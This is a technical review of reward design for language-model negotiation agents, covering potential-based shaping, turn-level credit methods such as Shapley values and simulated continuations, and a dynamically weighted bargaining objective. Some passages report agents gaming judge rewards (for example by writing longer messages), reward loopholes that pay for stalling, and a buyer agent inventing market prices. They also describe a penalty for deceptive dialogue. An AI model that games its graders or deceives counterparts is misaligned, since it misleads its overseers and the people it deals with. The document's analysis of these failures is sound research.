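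Some training methods would not benefit from a potential. GRPO, for example, usually compares only the total rewards of dialogues from the same scenario. Potential-based rewards add −Φ(s₀) to every total, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. To benefit from the potential, a method has to credit each turn only with the rewards that follow it. With γ = 1, a turn's credit is then the final score minus the value of the standing offer when the agent spoke. On the winding path, the credits are 4, 2, 3 and 0.

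### Endings and discounts

The potential has to be zero wherever a negotiation stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 100 points and the other worth nothing. If the designer gives the worthless ending a potential of 1,000 and the 100-point ending a potential of 10, the agent prefers the worthless ending unless it discounts the future very heavily.

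An easy mistake in bargaining is to keep the last offer's potential when the talks end. An agent that pushed the offer from 2 to 6 and then failed to reach a deal would keep 4 points of shaping reward. It would earn the same total by accepting an offer of 3, with 3 points for the deal and 1 for the rise from 2. Grześ points out that the rule also covers runs that stop at a time limit, so the potential must be zero when a negotiation runs out of turns.

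The γ in the formula must also match the agent's discount factor. Suppose the agent discounts by 0.9 per turn and the partner raises its offer from 2 to 6 on the first turn. Accepting on the next turn is worth 5.4, and waiting two more turns lowers that to about 4.4. If the designer leaves γ out of the formula, the agent earns 4 for the concession, and when it accepts, the 6 points for the deal and the −6 from the potential cancel out. The total is then 4 whenever the agent accepts, so it no longer has a reason to settle early.

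### When both sides learn

The 1999 theorem covers one agent in a fixed environment, so it applies to an agent training against a frozen partner. When both sides learn, there may be no single best policy to preserve, so researchers look instead at Nash equilibria, combinations of policies in which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based rewards leave the equilibria unchanged, but showed that these rewards can change which equilibrium the learners reach. Grześ credits Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) with a proof that the equilibria stay the same even when each player has its own potential.

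Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to potentials that change during learning, as long as the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent entered it. In a maze test with random potentials that never converged, a single agent still learned the shortest route of 41 steps, but it learned more slowly than an agent without shaping.

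Their other test was a game for two learners. One player first chooses between a safe state worth 5 points and a risky one, where the two score 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Without shaping, the players learned the 10-point solution less than 10 percent of the time. With random shaping rewards, they learned it more often, because the rewards changed how they explored. They never settled on losing 10 points, even when the potentials were meant to favour that result.

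Bargaining has many equilibria. If one side will accept nothing less than 7 points out of 10, the other does best to take 3, and this split is just as stable with the sides swapped. A shaping reward could leave both equilibria in place and still affect which side gets the 7 points.

The theorem also means that potential-based shaping gives an agent no reason to learn a new style if a fixed one is already a best policy, as it is with a partner that accepts every demand. Such shaping is more useful when a flexible policy would score higher but the agent has trouble finding it.

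### A reward built from concessions

*EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that resembles potential-based shaping but does not quite meet the conditions. One model chooses which of 28 emotions to express on each turn, and a second model, with seven billion parameters, writes the message. In the main task, a creditor and a debtor negotiate over an overdue payment. For each task, both models learned from 8,000 recorded negotiations between language models that expressed random emotions.

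The reward for the model that chooses emotions is

R = Σₜ (1 − t/30) · (partner's concessionₜ − agent's retreatₜ) ± 2

Concessions and retreats are measured as fractions of the gap between the partner's opening position and the agent's target. The last term is +2 for a deal and −2 for a breakdown. Although R adds up moves turn by turn, the model receives it as one number at the end.

Without the time weight, the sum would depend only on where the two sides started and finished. Suppose the partner opens at 0, the agent opens at its target of 1, and they settle at x. The partner has then conceded x and the agent has retreated by 1 − x, counting acceptance of an offer as a move to it. The sum is x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1, so a better deal would always earn more, whatever route led to it.

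The time weight removes this guarantee. Suppose the partner concedes 0.45 on turn 1, and the agent holds out until turn 10 and then concedes 0.55. The deal is worth 0.45 to the agent, and the sum is

0.45 × 29/30 − 0.55 × 20/30 ≈ 0.07

If the two sides instead approach each other at the same pace and meet at 0.5, the sum is 0. The agent earns more from the worse deal because its partner conceded early and the agent conceded late. The reward therefore favours holding firm, and by turn 30 the agent's concessions no longer reduce its reward.

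The reward term for closing a deal limits this effect. If neither side moves outside the gap, the worst possible deal earns about 1.03, while the best possible breakdown earns about −1.03. Holding firm therefore benefits the agent only if a deal follows, and the agent never has a reason to walk away from bad terms. The agent also doesn't gain by provoking retreats. When the partner withdraws a concession and makes it again later, the withdrawal lowers the agent's reward by more than the repeated concession raises it.

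### Scoring the outcome, the dialogue or the turn

Long and colleagues also tried a language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, as a judge. They told it to reward proposals close to the agent's target and arguments based on the scenario, and to penalise giving in, vagueness and repetition. They trained each model on three signals: R itself, the judge's score for the whole dialogue copied to every turn, and the judge's separate score for each turn. The table shows the results in 20 new debt negotiations. A utility of 100 means the agent reached its target, and failed talks count as 0.

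| Training signal | Emotion model: deals | Emotion model: utility | Writing model: deals | Writing model: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, from the concessions and outcome | 95% | 63.6 | 85% | 54.5 |
| Judge's score for the dialogue | 85% | 60.0 | 90% | 69.7 |
| Judge's score for each turn | 80% | 61.0 | 90% | 72.2 |

Long and colleagues conclude that the outcome works better for choosing emotions and the turn-level judge works better for writing messages. The evidence for this is weak. Results varied so much between negotiations (standard deviations of 34 to 38 points) that the small differences between emotion models could easily be chance. The writing model did much better with either judge than with R, but scoring each turn separately was barely better than scoring the whole dialogue.

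The turn-level judge made the agent firmer. After learning by imitation, the writing model closed every deal, at an average value of 69.8. After training with the judge, it closed 90 percent, its deals were worth 80.2 on average, and its talks lasted 15 rounds instead of 10. In another run, the judge's below-average scores counted half as much. That agent closed every deal and averaged 82.5, so a milder version of the same signal may work better. None of these measurements show whether the agent's offers depended on what its partner did.

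### Four handwritten rewards

Before language models were commonly used as judges, designers wrote their ideas of good bargaining into formulas. *INA* (Ahmad, Saurabh and colleagues, 2023) trained an electronics seller that could change the price and add or remove accessories. The seller was built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained with a weighted sum of four rewards.

| Reward | What it measures | Weight |
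|---|---|---|
| Intent | How confidently a separate classifier recognises the move the agent meant to make | 0.2 |
| Price gap | The final price divided by the seller's first price | 0.2 |
| Strategy | Whether the seller accepts offers above its minimum price | 0.3 |
| Interactiveness | How much a message differs in wording from the agent's earlier messages of the same kind | 0.2 |

The intent and interactiveness rewards don't depend on the deal, and the agent can earn them with every message. If the rewards are summed over a dialogue, the agent gains by talking longer. The interactiveness reward also compares the wording of messages rather than the offers in them, so a seller that rewords the same asking price each time would score well.

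The strategy reward has a different problem. For an offer above the minimum, the seller gains e^((offer − minimum)/minimum) if it accepts and loses the same amount if it refuses. Ahmad and colleagues wanted the seller to refuse offers below its minimum, but their formula gives 0 for such an offer whether the seller accepts or refuses. If a failed sale earns no price-gap reward, the total reward is then higher for selling at a loss than for refusing.

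Three evaluators each held 15 conversations with the seller and rated its bargaining 1.8 on average, on a scale from 1 to 3. The rating was 1.2 without the price-gap reward and 1.6 when any other single reward was removed. Some of the ratings for rival systems are below 1, the lowest possible score. Ahmad and colleagues also didn't compare prices or deal rates, so it is unclear whether the four rewards made the seller a better bargainer.

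### Does a turn-level reward build in the strategy?

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar object that turn-level rewards need a judge or a concession rule that "bakes in the strategy prior the policy should learn". The agent then learns the designer's view of when to concede, including any mistakes in it, and has little to discover if that view is right.

*EmoDistill* supports their objection, because the judge's instructions describe a firm negotiator and the agent became firmer. The choice of judge also affects which messages are rated as good. When Long and colleagues rescored 4,000 training messages with a different language model, DeepSeek-V3, its preferences matched the original judge's only 59.3 percent of the time.

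Potential-based shaping addresses much of the objection. A designer who thinks a rising offer is a good sign can build that belief into the potential without changing the best policy, even if the belief is wrong. But a bad potential can slow learning, as it did in Devlin and Kudenko's maze, and researchers usually stop training a language model long before it reaches the best policy, so the designer's beliefs can still influence the agent's final style.

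The influence of turn-level shaping could also be helpful. Tabacof and Joglekar acknowledge that it might change their result for small models. Their final reward also influences strategy, since its penalties for long talks and for no deal push the seller to settle.

### Paying for honesty

Sometimes the designer wants to change the goal, for example to include honesty. Holding firm and conceding are ways to get a good deal, so it makes sense to let the agent learn when each works. But many users would want the agent to be honest even if that lowered their score. A reward based only on points gives the agent no reason to avoid a lie that works, such as when Hua and colleagues' Craigslist buyer invented market prices.

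Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, penalise an agent for leaving its listener with false beliefs. Their measure is

misalignment = (|φ − bₙ| − |φ − b₀|) / n

Here φ is a list of true facts, b₀ is what the listener believed at the start, bₙ is what it believes after the agent's n messages, and the bars give the total difference between the two lists inside them. A language model estimates the beliefs from the dialogue. Suppose a house has no garage, and the buyer's confidence that it has one rises from 50 to 90 percent over four messages from the seller. The misalignment is then 0.4/4, or 0.1.

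Twenty people rated the deception in 60 dialogues. Their ratings correlated more strongly with this measure (0.79) than with the number of false statements (0.61). The measure can also detect deception that involves no false statements, such as feigned interest in a worthless item.

Apart from the division by n, the measure is a difference in potentials, where the potential is the listener's distance from the truth. A designer could apply it turn by turn, as the change in that distance after each message, and the total would be the same. Because this potential is not zero at the end, it changes the goal, as the designer intends. The measure penalizes only false beliefs that last until the end, so the agent can lie without penalty if it corrects the lie before then. Dividing by n also creates a loophole, because the penalty for the same false belief is half as large after eight messages as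 after four.

Abdulhai and colleagues computed the penalty once per dialogue and used it to train Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to persuade buyers to visit a house. Misalignment fell to 0.11, compared with 0.42 for the untrained model and 0.49 for Meta's instruction-tuned version. The task score was 0.40, about a quarter lower than the other models' 0.52 and 0.53, though Abdulhai and colleagues do not consider this a significant sacrifice.

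Training for honesty may not have to lower the task score that much. The paper describes a reward that combines task success with the penalty, but labels this model as trained to minimise deception, so task success may have had little weight. Another version, trained to imitate a filtered set of dialogues, still had a task score of 0.52, with a misalignment of 0.25.

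## How can credit for a deal be divided among the turns that led to it?

To use a potential, a designer must decide in advance how promising each state of a negotiation is. Researchers can instead start from a finished dialogue and work out how much each of the agent's turns contributed to the result. They have done this with a language model's ratings, a formula from game theory and simulated continuations. Others keep a single score at the end and use a second network to estimate how much each turn changed the agent's prospects.

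Most of these experiments take place in SOTOPIA, a role-play environment where two characters with private goals hold a conversation. In some scenarios they haggle over a phone or a dresser, and in others a character tries to get a friend to watch a comedy or to share a garden fairly. There are 90 scenarios, 14 of them classed as hard. A language model rates how far each character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10, and separately rates believability, relationship, knowledge gained, secrets kept, social rules and financial benefit. The scores therefore depend on the model's judgment, whereas in the books-and-balls game they are the value of a deal.

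### A judge that rates each utterance

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, had GPT-4o play both sides of 100 scenarios. GPT-4o then read each finished dialogue and rated every utterance. The reward for utterance t is

rₜ = G · Aₜ

Each utterance's reward is G × Aₜ, where G is the goal score for the whole dialogue and Aₜ is GPT-4o's rating, from 0 to 1, of how much the utterance contributed to that score. In a dialogue with a goal score of 9, an utterance rated 1 gets a reward of 9 and one rated 0.5 gets 4.5. In a dialogue with a goal score of 2, the same ratings give rewards of 2 and 1. The ratings don't have to add up to 1, so several utterances can get full credit.

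Yu and colleagues repeat this for two more dimensions, relationship and knowledge, then rescale the three rewards and average them. They train a seven-billion-parameter reward model to predict this average from only the dialogue so far. The agent, already trained to imitate GPT-4o, writes 16 possible replies at a given point in a dialogue, and GRPO raises the probability of the replies that the reward model scores higher. Each reply gets its reward immediately, regardless of how the partner would have answered.

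The table shows the goal scores on the hard scenarios when the partner was the imitation model.

| How the agent's utterances earn rewards | Goal score |
|---|---|
| No rewards, imitation only | 6.76 |
| Every utterance earns the full goal score | 5.61 |
| One chosen utterance earns the full goal score | 6.64 |
| The utterances share the goal score between them | 6.74 |
| Each utterance earns the goal score times its own rating | 7.21 |
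| The same, averaged with relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |

The outcome-only version gives every utterance the full score, and it made the agent worse than imitation alone. It differs from the final-score training in the price games, where the agent plays its own negotiations to the end and receives their actual scores. The outcome-only version instead trains a reward model to predict the final score from part of a recorded dialogue, and the agent maximises that prediction one reply at a time. The table is good evidence about how to label utterances for a reward model, but it doesn't test ordinary final-score training.

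Knowing how the dialogue ended made a large difference to the ratings. When GPT-4o rated each utterance using only the preceding dialogue, the trained agent scored 6.69, slightly less than the imitation model. Knowing the ending probably matters in bargaining too, where a refusal on turn two may look like a mistake until the partner concedes on turn four.

With GPT-4o as its partner, the agent scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios and 8.31 on all 90, compared with 6.97 and 8.19 for GPT-4o itself. In a separate test on the hard scenarios, the agent's lead over the imitation model depended on which partner both talked to. The lead was 1.5 points with GPT-4o, which had written the training dialogues, but 0.8 with Qwen2.5-72B, 0.4 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

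### Averaging over every order

A judge that rates utterances directly follows no fixed rule for dividing credit. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the earnings of a team among its members. They treat the agent's utterances as the team. The credit for utterance i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

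Here n is the number of utterances, and S runs over every group of utterances that leaves out utterance i, including the empty group. The value v(S) is the agent's expected score if the dialogue so far contains only the utterances in S. The last bracket is the change in expected score when utterance i is added to S, and the fraction in front makes every order of adding the utterances count equally.

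Suppose an agent first asks what its partner wants and then makes an offer. These invented values show the expected score with each combination of the two utterances:

| Utterances kept | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4 |
| Question only | 5 |
| Offer only | 6 |
| Both | 9 |

If the calculation adds the question first, the question contributes 1 and the offer 4. If it adds the offer first, the offer contributes 2 and the question 3. The averages are 2 for the question and 3 for the offer, which sum to the 5 points that the two utterances added. A simpler method would delete one utterance at a time from the full dialogue and measure how much the score falls. That would credit the question with 3 and the offer with 4. These credits total 7 points, 2 too many, because both include the benefit of combining the utterances.

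To estimate v(S), Feng and colleagues keep the chosen utterances and the partner's replies to them, then have language models finish the conversation twice. SOTOPIA's judge scores the endings. The values may be unreliable when removing turns leaves a conversation that makes little sense, for example because a later message refers to an offer that is no longer there.

Even eight utterances can form 256 groups, so the program samples 98 of them and estimates the credits by regression. It is more likely to pick very small groups, which show what an utterance does alone, and nearly complete groups, which show what an utterance adds to the rest.

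The method then rescales the credits to a range of 0 to 10. In one of the paper's examples, Mia wants to finish a video game while her friend Benjamin wants help with a speech. Her four utterances have Shapley values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which become 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. Her last utterance gets 0 even though it helped a little. If the program rescales every dialogue separately, as this example suggests, the best utterance gets 10 even in a disastrous dialogue. After rescaling, the credits no longer add up to the improvement in the score.

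Feng and colleagues train a reward model on these credits, then use it to train the agent with GRPO. On the hard scenarios, with GPT-4o as both partner and grader, their agent scored 7.18. They describe this as a 7.5 percent improvement on the method of Yu and colleagues, which scored 6.68 in their own rerun. Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17, so the advantage almost disappears if each team's own figure is right.

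The paper does not test an outcome-only version. Using the simulated endings without the Shapley formula gave 6.89, and using the formula without simulated endings gave 6.96. The second variant is hard to interpret because the paper describes it as giving every group of utterances the score of the full dialogue. Adding an utterance to a group would then never change the group's score, so no utterance would earn credit.

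Five expert raters preferred the new reward model's division of credit in 67 percent of comparisons and the older model's in 16 percent. In one dialogue that Feng and colleagues use to illustrate the new model's ratings, a buyer wants to pay less than $500 for a phone. He offers $500, then goes back down to $480. When the seller lowers her price from $550 to $510, he repeats $480 and says he will otherwise look elsewhere. The new model rated this message highly, while other models tended to treat the threat to leave as uncooperative.

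The buyer may well be right to hold out, since $510 is above his target, but he answered a $40 concession by repeating his bid. If the reward model rates this message equally highly whether or not the seller has just conceded, the agent will learn to ignore concessions. Researchers could test for this by comparing the model's ratings of the message in the dialogue with and without the concession.

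### Playing each reply to the end

*STRETCH the Boundaries* (Yu, Lee and Feng, 2026) applies simulation directly to bargaining, with the agent as the buyer in the Craigslist task. (Its lead author, Yajie Yu, is not the Yu of *SOTOPIA-RL*.) For each reply the agent might send, the program simulates the rest of the negotiation several times and bases the reply's reward on how many simulations end in a deal that meets the buyer's target. Lewis and colleagues used similar simulations in 2017, but to choose which message to send rather than to provide a training reward.

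Suppose the program simulates eight endings for each of two replies. If the first leads to six successful deals and the second to two, the first gets three times the reward. The method doesn't require a theory of what makes a good message, and a refusal can get a high reward if it tends to bring a better offer later. But eight simulations give only a rough estimate. If a reply's true success rate is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 18 percentage points, so the program could easily miss a small improvement.

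Counting successful deals also discards information about price. With a target of $150, a reply that leads to a price of $100 gets no more credit than one that leads to $149. The agent learns to meet its target and is rewarded for bargaining harder only when the target becomes stricter.

A second part of the method makes this happen. The same language model also writes the buyer's targets and earns a reward for making them neither too easy nor too hard:

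reward = (p · (1 − p))^α

Here p is the share of attempts in which the buyer succeeds, and α controls how sharply the reward peaks. When α is 1, the reward is 0.25 if the buyer succeeds half the time and 0.09 if it succeeds nine times out of ten. After every round of training, the model also learns by imitating its successful negotiations.

The targets soon specify tactics as well as prices. An early one is to aim for $150, pay no more than $180 and be polite. One from the sixth round sets an absolute limit of $110. Under it, the buyer is to offer $100, criticise the item and, if the seller refuses, offer $115 (above the limit) while demanding a receipt and a warranty. A buyer that follows these instructions reacts to a refusal, but the target specifies the reaction in advance.

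The trained version of Qwen2.5-7B closed 79 percent of its negotiations, compared with 33 percent before training. The price fell from 83 to 61 percent of the initial price, and the average negotiation shortened from 10.2 to 7.3 turns. Another self-play method, R-Zero, closed 72 percent of its negotiations, at 69 percent of the initial price.

Yu, Lee and Feng did not train the same agent with a single reward at the end for comparison, so these gains can't be attributed to the turn-level reward. Without imitation of successful negotiations, the agent closed only 47 percent of its talks and paid 76 percent of the initial price. GPT-4o-mini played the seller and also judged success in training and evaluation, and the researchers acknowledge that the agent may have adapted to that model's habits.

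### Rewards for progress over a whole dialogue

Turn-level rewards for progress are also called process rewards, and designers usually combine them with a reward for the outcome. Explicit policy optimization (EPO), a method from 2025, trains a model to propose strategies in its own words for another model to carry out in conversation. In tests by Feng and colleagues, EPO scored 6.81 on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, compared with 5.90 for the untrained model. They did not test a version of EPO trained on the outcome alone.

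*SOCIALRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did make this comparison, but for general social dialogue. (Hua and colleagues use the same name for a different method, and the lead author, Jianing Wang, is not the Wang cited for *RAGEN* or *IB-RL*.) The agent plays whole dialogues, usually of 10 to 20 turns. After each utterance, a language model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six dimensions and checks whether the utterance meets them. The dimensions are progress towards the goal, choice of tactic, handling of the relationship, consistency with the character, coherence, and quality as a conversational turn.

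The score on each dimension is the share of its criteria met. If an offer meets two of the three criteria for progress, it scores 0.67 on that dimension. The judge also classifies the dialogue as early, middle or late and weights the dimensions by stage, with more weight on rapport early and on the goal in the middle. The agent receives 0.3 times the weighted score at every turn and the full outcome reward at the end.

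The training algorithm is PPO. The next table shows how often versions of Qwen2.5-7B achieved their goals with GPT-5.5 as the partner.

| Version | Goals achieved |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.5% |
| Imitation of GPT-4o | 57.9% |
| PPO with the outcome reward only | 53.2% |
| PPO with process and outcome rewards | 63.3% |
| GRPO with process and outcome rewards | 53.4% |

Adding the process rewards raised the success rate by 10 percentage points with PPO, which is the clearest evidence in these studies that turn-level rewards can improve on an outcome reward. But the agent trained with GRPO on the same rewards did barely better than the untrained model, so the choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the choice of reward.

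Wang and colleagues attribute this to how each algorithm calculates the expected reward it compares results against. PPO's second network predicts future reward separately for each situation, so its prediction can be lower after a refusal than after an acceptance. Their version of GRPO subtracts the same average reward whatever has happened in the dialogue, which makes its updates noisier.

The weak result for the outcome reward may be partly due to how little information the reward contained. The judge for goal achievement gives 1 only if the partner clearly agrees and 0 otherwise, so two failed dialogues earn the same reward even if one came close to success. A bargaining score usually distinguishes better results from worse ones, at least when both dialogues end in a deal. Training for only 100 iterations may also have contributed, since learning from an outcome alone tends to be slower.

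Varying the weights from turn to turn made less difference than using process rewards at all. Equal weights at every turn gave a success rate of 58.7 percent, and a preset schedule that changed the weights from early to late turns gave 60.4 percent. Letting the judge choose the weights gave 63.3 percent.

The process rewards could also change what the agent tries to achieve, because they are not potential-based and nothing cancels them at the end. Suppose the agent scores 0.7 on every utterance and success is worth 1. With the paper's discount of 0.95 per turn, the total reward is about 1.8 if the agent succeeds on turn five, but about 2.7 if it talks for 20 turns and fails. If the dialogue stops when the agent succeeds, the agent may therefore get more reward by delaying success. Wang and colleagues don't report whether their agent's dialogues became longer.

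The language model Qwen3.5-35B scored individual turns, and another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the results. Qwen therefore did not grade the finished agent, but DeepSeek apparently judged results in both training and testing. On 100 dialogues, human ratings correlated well with both the turn scores (0.82) and the goal scores (0.93).

### Credit without a reward for each turn

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, February 2026) supports the opposing view. It used self-play to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which played both characters in SOTOPIA. (Bowen Jiang, the lead author, is not the Jiang of *Iterative Policy Optimization*.) When a conversation ended, GPT-5 rated each character on all seven SOTOPIA criteria. The combined rating was that character's only reward, with no scores for individual utterances.

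Like a final-score reward, this one is given at the end of the negotiation, but it measures more than the deal. An agent can earn reward by being believable or improving the relationship, even if it doesn't achieve its goal.

Jiang and colleagues divide the credit by using PPO at two levels, turns and words. At the end of every turn, a network estimates the agent's eventual score, and the changes in this estimate show how much each turn helped. The method then gives each turn's credit as a reward at the end of that turn and spreads it over the turn's words.

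Suppose the network estimates a final score of 5 at the start, 6 after the agent's first turn and 4 after its second, and the third turn ends the dialogue with a score of 7. With no discounting and a one-turn lookahead, the credits are +1, −2 and +3. The second turn gets negative credit because the estimate fell, even though the dialogue ended well. These credits have the same form as potential-based shaping, with the network's estimate as the potential, so in principle they leave the goal unchanged.

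Jiang and colleagues then had their agent and one trained by the method of Yu and colleagues each hold 100 conversations with the untrained model. Jiang and colleagues' agent received higher ratings. Its lead was larger on five additional criteria not used in training, especially seeking compromise.

This result shows that an agent can develop useful conversational habits without turn-level rewards. It is weaker evidence that final-score rewards work better than turn-level ones, because the two agents also had different training partners and algorithms, and they did not talk to each other. The grader, GPT-5-Chat, may also have favored the new agent, whose rewards came from a related model, while the older agent had learned from GPT-4o's ratings.

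The result is also hard to apply to bargaining because both characters in this environment write their messages for a turn at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's offer until the next turn. Conversations last at most five turns for each character, which leaves few chances to adjust to a concession.

Both this agent and the outcome-only agent of Wang and colleagues used PPO, but only one improved much. The difference may come from the final reward. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict on the goal, seven graded ratings can distinguish a poor conversation from a very poor one. Neither team varied only the form of the final reward.

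### Learning to please the judge

An agent can raise a judge's score without getting better at its task. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the imitation model averaged 37 words per utterance, the agent rewarded only for its goal averaged 52, and the agent with all three rewards averaged 77. Yu and colleagues treat the longer messages as a sign that training has not reduced the agent to short, repetitive replies. But the agent may also have learned that GPT-4o gives longer messages higher ratings.

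Another of their results fits this explanation. An agent rewarded only for maintaining the relationship had a goal score of 7.24, almost the same as the 7.21 of an agent rewarded for pursuing the goal. Yu and colleagues suggest that good relationships may help people achieve their goals, but both rewards may also be higher for messages with a certain feature, such as length.

Yu and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several replies written by the imitation model, without training the agent on them. The three-part reward model, which had produced the best trained agent, raised the goal score only from 6.76 to 6.85. The model trained on shared goal scores, which had been useless for training the agent, raised it to 7.20. This suggests that the three-part reward model's advantage in training did not come simply from being better at recognising good replies.

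Four other language models agreed with GPT-4o that the trained agent was better than the imitation model, rating it 0.9 to 1.5 points higher. GPT-4o also scored the agent trained with three rewards 0.60 points above the one rewarded only for its goal, but human raters put that difference at 0.09. They rated 28 conversations per method, too few to measure such a small difference precisely, but their ratings suggest that much of the gain from the extra rewards appeared only in GPT-4o's scores.

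Training with the three rewards also made the agent worse at keeping secrets, which could hurt it in bargaining. SOTOPIA scores secret-keeping from −10 to 0, and the average over all 90 scenarios fell from −0.09 for the imitation model to −0.61 for the trained agent. None of the three rewards penalised revealing a secret. A negotiator's most important secret is often its reservation value, so a reward for openness or for exchanging knowledge needs a separate check on what the agent reveals.

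Designers can limit such gaming in several ways. Yu and colleagues combine dimensions so that the agent can't do well by exploiting only one, though it can still exploit a weakness that they all share. Wang and colleagues use concrete pass-or-fail criteria and cap each dimension at half the total weight. Jiang and colleagues, who also encountered reward hacking, filter out poor-quality turns. Their agent still receives its reward at the end, but the filtering reintroduces some judgement of individual turns.

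Programmed rules can check some requirements without a judge's opinion. Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization (REPO), a 2026 method for training a hotel-price negotiator on Alibaba's travel platform, takes the score from a reward model trained on human preferences and adjusts it using a language-model judge and programmed rules. The rules can catch errors that a fluent message might hide, such as a misstated number. But the judge also rewards the agent for following the company's standard procedure, so part of the reward is for keeping to a script, even though REPO's designers also want the agent to persuade people in a less scripted way.

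### Higher scores and rigid bargaining

All these methods compare things the agent might say, either by removing utterances (the Shapley value) or by trying different replies (simulated continuations). Testing for rigidity requires varying the partner's moves instead. None of the SOTOPIA studies included such a test, and neither did Yu, Lee and Feng's price negotiations.

The measures they did use can't replace such a test. A higher rating for seeking compromise, for example, could mean that an agent has learned when to give way or that it now gives way to everyone. Feng and colleagues found that their agent's goal score was 18 percent lower with Gemini 3 Pro as the partner than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent may have failed to adapt to a more capable partner, but even an agent that adapted well could score lower against a tougher one.

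Better credit assignment doesn't necessarily make a negotiation agent more flexible. If a simulated seller usually gives in to a repeated low bid, a buyer trained against it will learn to repeat the bid, and will learn this sooner than it would from the final score alone.

The process rewards of Wang and colleagues come closest to rewarding responsiveness directly. One dimension rewards the agent for holding firm or softening as the situation requires, and another penalises repetition and replies that ignore the partner's last message. Removing the first lowered the success rate from 63.3 to 56.1 percent, so it evidently helped the agent achieve its goals. Wang and colleagues still list "rigidity under unexpected opponent moves" and compromising too much among the faults that remain when both dimensions are used. Their proposed remedies include a broader range of training situations and a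 model of the opponent, which would change the training rather than the reward.

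## Can the objective change while the negotiation is under way?

Most of the methods described so far fix the agent's objective before it starts to bargain. In *ASTRA*, Kwon and colleagues change the objective during the negotiation. Before each offer, their agent classifies the partner's latest move, decides how much the partner's points should count, and searches for good offers under that weighting. They call this objective a "dynamic reward", but the agent uses it only to plan its next offer and does not learn from it.

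The figures here are from the paper's first version, from March 2025. Kwon and colleagues published a conference version that November, which has a new title but describes the same three stages.

### From the partner's last offer to a counter-offer

The task is CaSiNo, the campsite game that Hua and colleagues also used. The two sides divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each side values its favourite item at 5 points a package, its second choice at 4 and its third at 3, so all nine packages together are worth 36 points to either side. Suppose the agent likes food best and firewood least, and the partner has the opposite preferences.

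The agent first asks what the partner wants. If the answer is unclear, it assumes that the partner's preferences are the reverse of its own. This assumption can make the agent overestimate what an offer is worth to the partner. For example, if both sides like food best, an offer that the agent scores as 27 points for itself and 15 for the partner is worth only 9 to the partner.

Once the partner has made some offers, the agent labels their fairness and the partner's stance. An offer is fair if the two sides' scores are within 4 points of each other, or if the partner asks for no more than half of its own maximum. The partner's stance is generous if its latest offer asks for fewer points for itself than the one before, greedy if it asks for more, and neutral if it asks for the same. For example, a partner is generous if it first asks for all the firewood and two packages of water (23 points),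 then for all the firewood and one package of water (19 points).

GPT-4o, which makes the agent's decisions, then picks two numbers, λ and M, and runs a solver on this problem:

maximise Sₐ + (1 − λ) · Sₚ, subject to Sₐ ≤ M

Sₐ is the agent's score and Sₚ is the partner's. M caps what the agent may ask for. The partner's points have no weight when λ is 1 and the same weight as the agent's own when λ is 0. They never have more weight than the agent's, although Kwon and colleagues describe values near 0 as favouring the partner.

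In their simulations, λ averaged 0.3 with generous partners, 0.5 to 0.6 with neutral ones and 0.8 to 0.9 with greedy ones. The fairness of the offer changed these averages by at most 0.1. The program generates several candidate offers by repeating the search with λ up to 0.3 higher or lower and with caps up to 10 points lower.

In the last stage, the agent chooses among the candidates. A language model playing the partner rates each one on how much the partner would gain from it and on how well it would serve as a step towards a final deal. The first rating counts for three-quarters of the score and the second for one-quarter, so an offer rated 8 and 4 scores 7 out of 10. GPT-4o also picks the most suitable of nine tactics, some competitive and some collaborative, and ranks the candidates by how well they fit it. The agent sends the partner the offer with the best weighted sum of the score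 and the ranking.

Fixed rules govern how the talks end. The agent accepts any offer that is at least as good for it as its own latest proposal. It walks away if the partner makes no concession for three turns in a row, or if the partner twice offers less than the agent's BATNA after a warning.

### What λ does, and what the cap does

Without a cap, the solver can decide about each package separately. Keeping a package of firewood adds 3 to the objective, and giving it away adds 5(1 − λ). The agent therefore gives up the firewood only if λ is below 0.4. It always keeps the food, and it keeps the water unless λ is exactly 0, when it is indifferent.

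With item values of 3, 4 and 5, no other pair of preferences has a threshold higher than 0.4. So without a cap, the typical λ for a greedy partner and the typical λ for a neutral one always produce the same offer, in which the agent keeps everything. If both sides rank the items the same way, every point the agent gives up is worth exactly one point to the partner, so with any λ above 0, the agent's best offer is to take as much as the cap allows.

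The table shows the best offers when the preferences are opposed, with the agent's points first.

| Cap on the agent's points | λ = 0.9 (greedy partner) | λ = 0.5 (neutral partner) | λ = 0.3 (generous partner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36–0 | 36–0 | 27–15 |
| 30 | 30–10 | 30–10 | 27–15 |
| 29 | 29–9 | 27–15 | 27–15 |
| 27 | 27–15 | 27–15 | 27–15 |
| 26 | 26–14 | 26–14 | 23–19 |

(The solver code that Kwon and colleagues print also guarantees the agent at least 10 points and the partner at least 5. This turns 36–0 into 33–5 and leaves the rest of the table unchanged.)

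The cap strongly affects the agent's offers. Lowering it from 30 to 27 improves the offer to a greedy partner exactly as much as treating that partner as generous would. At a cap of 27, the agent makes the same offer to all three partners.

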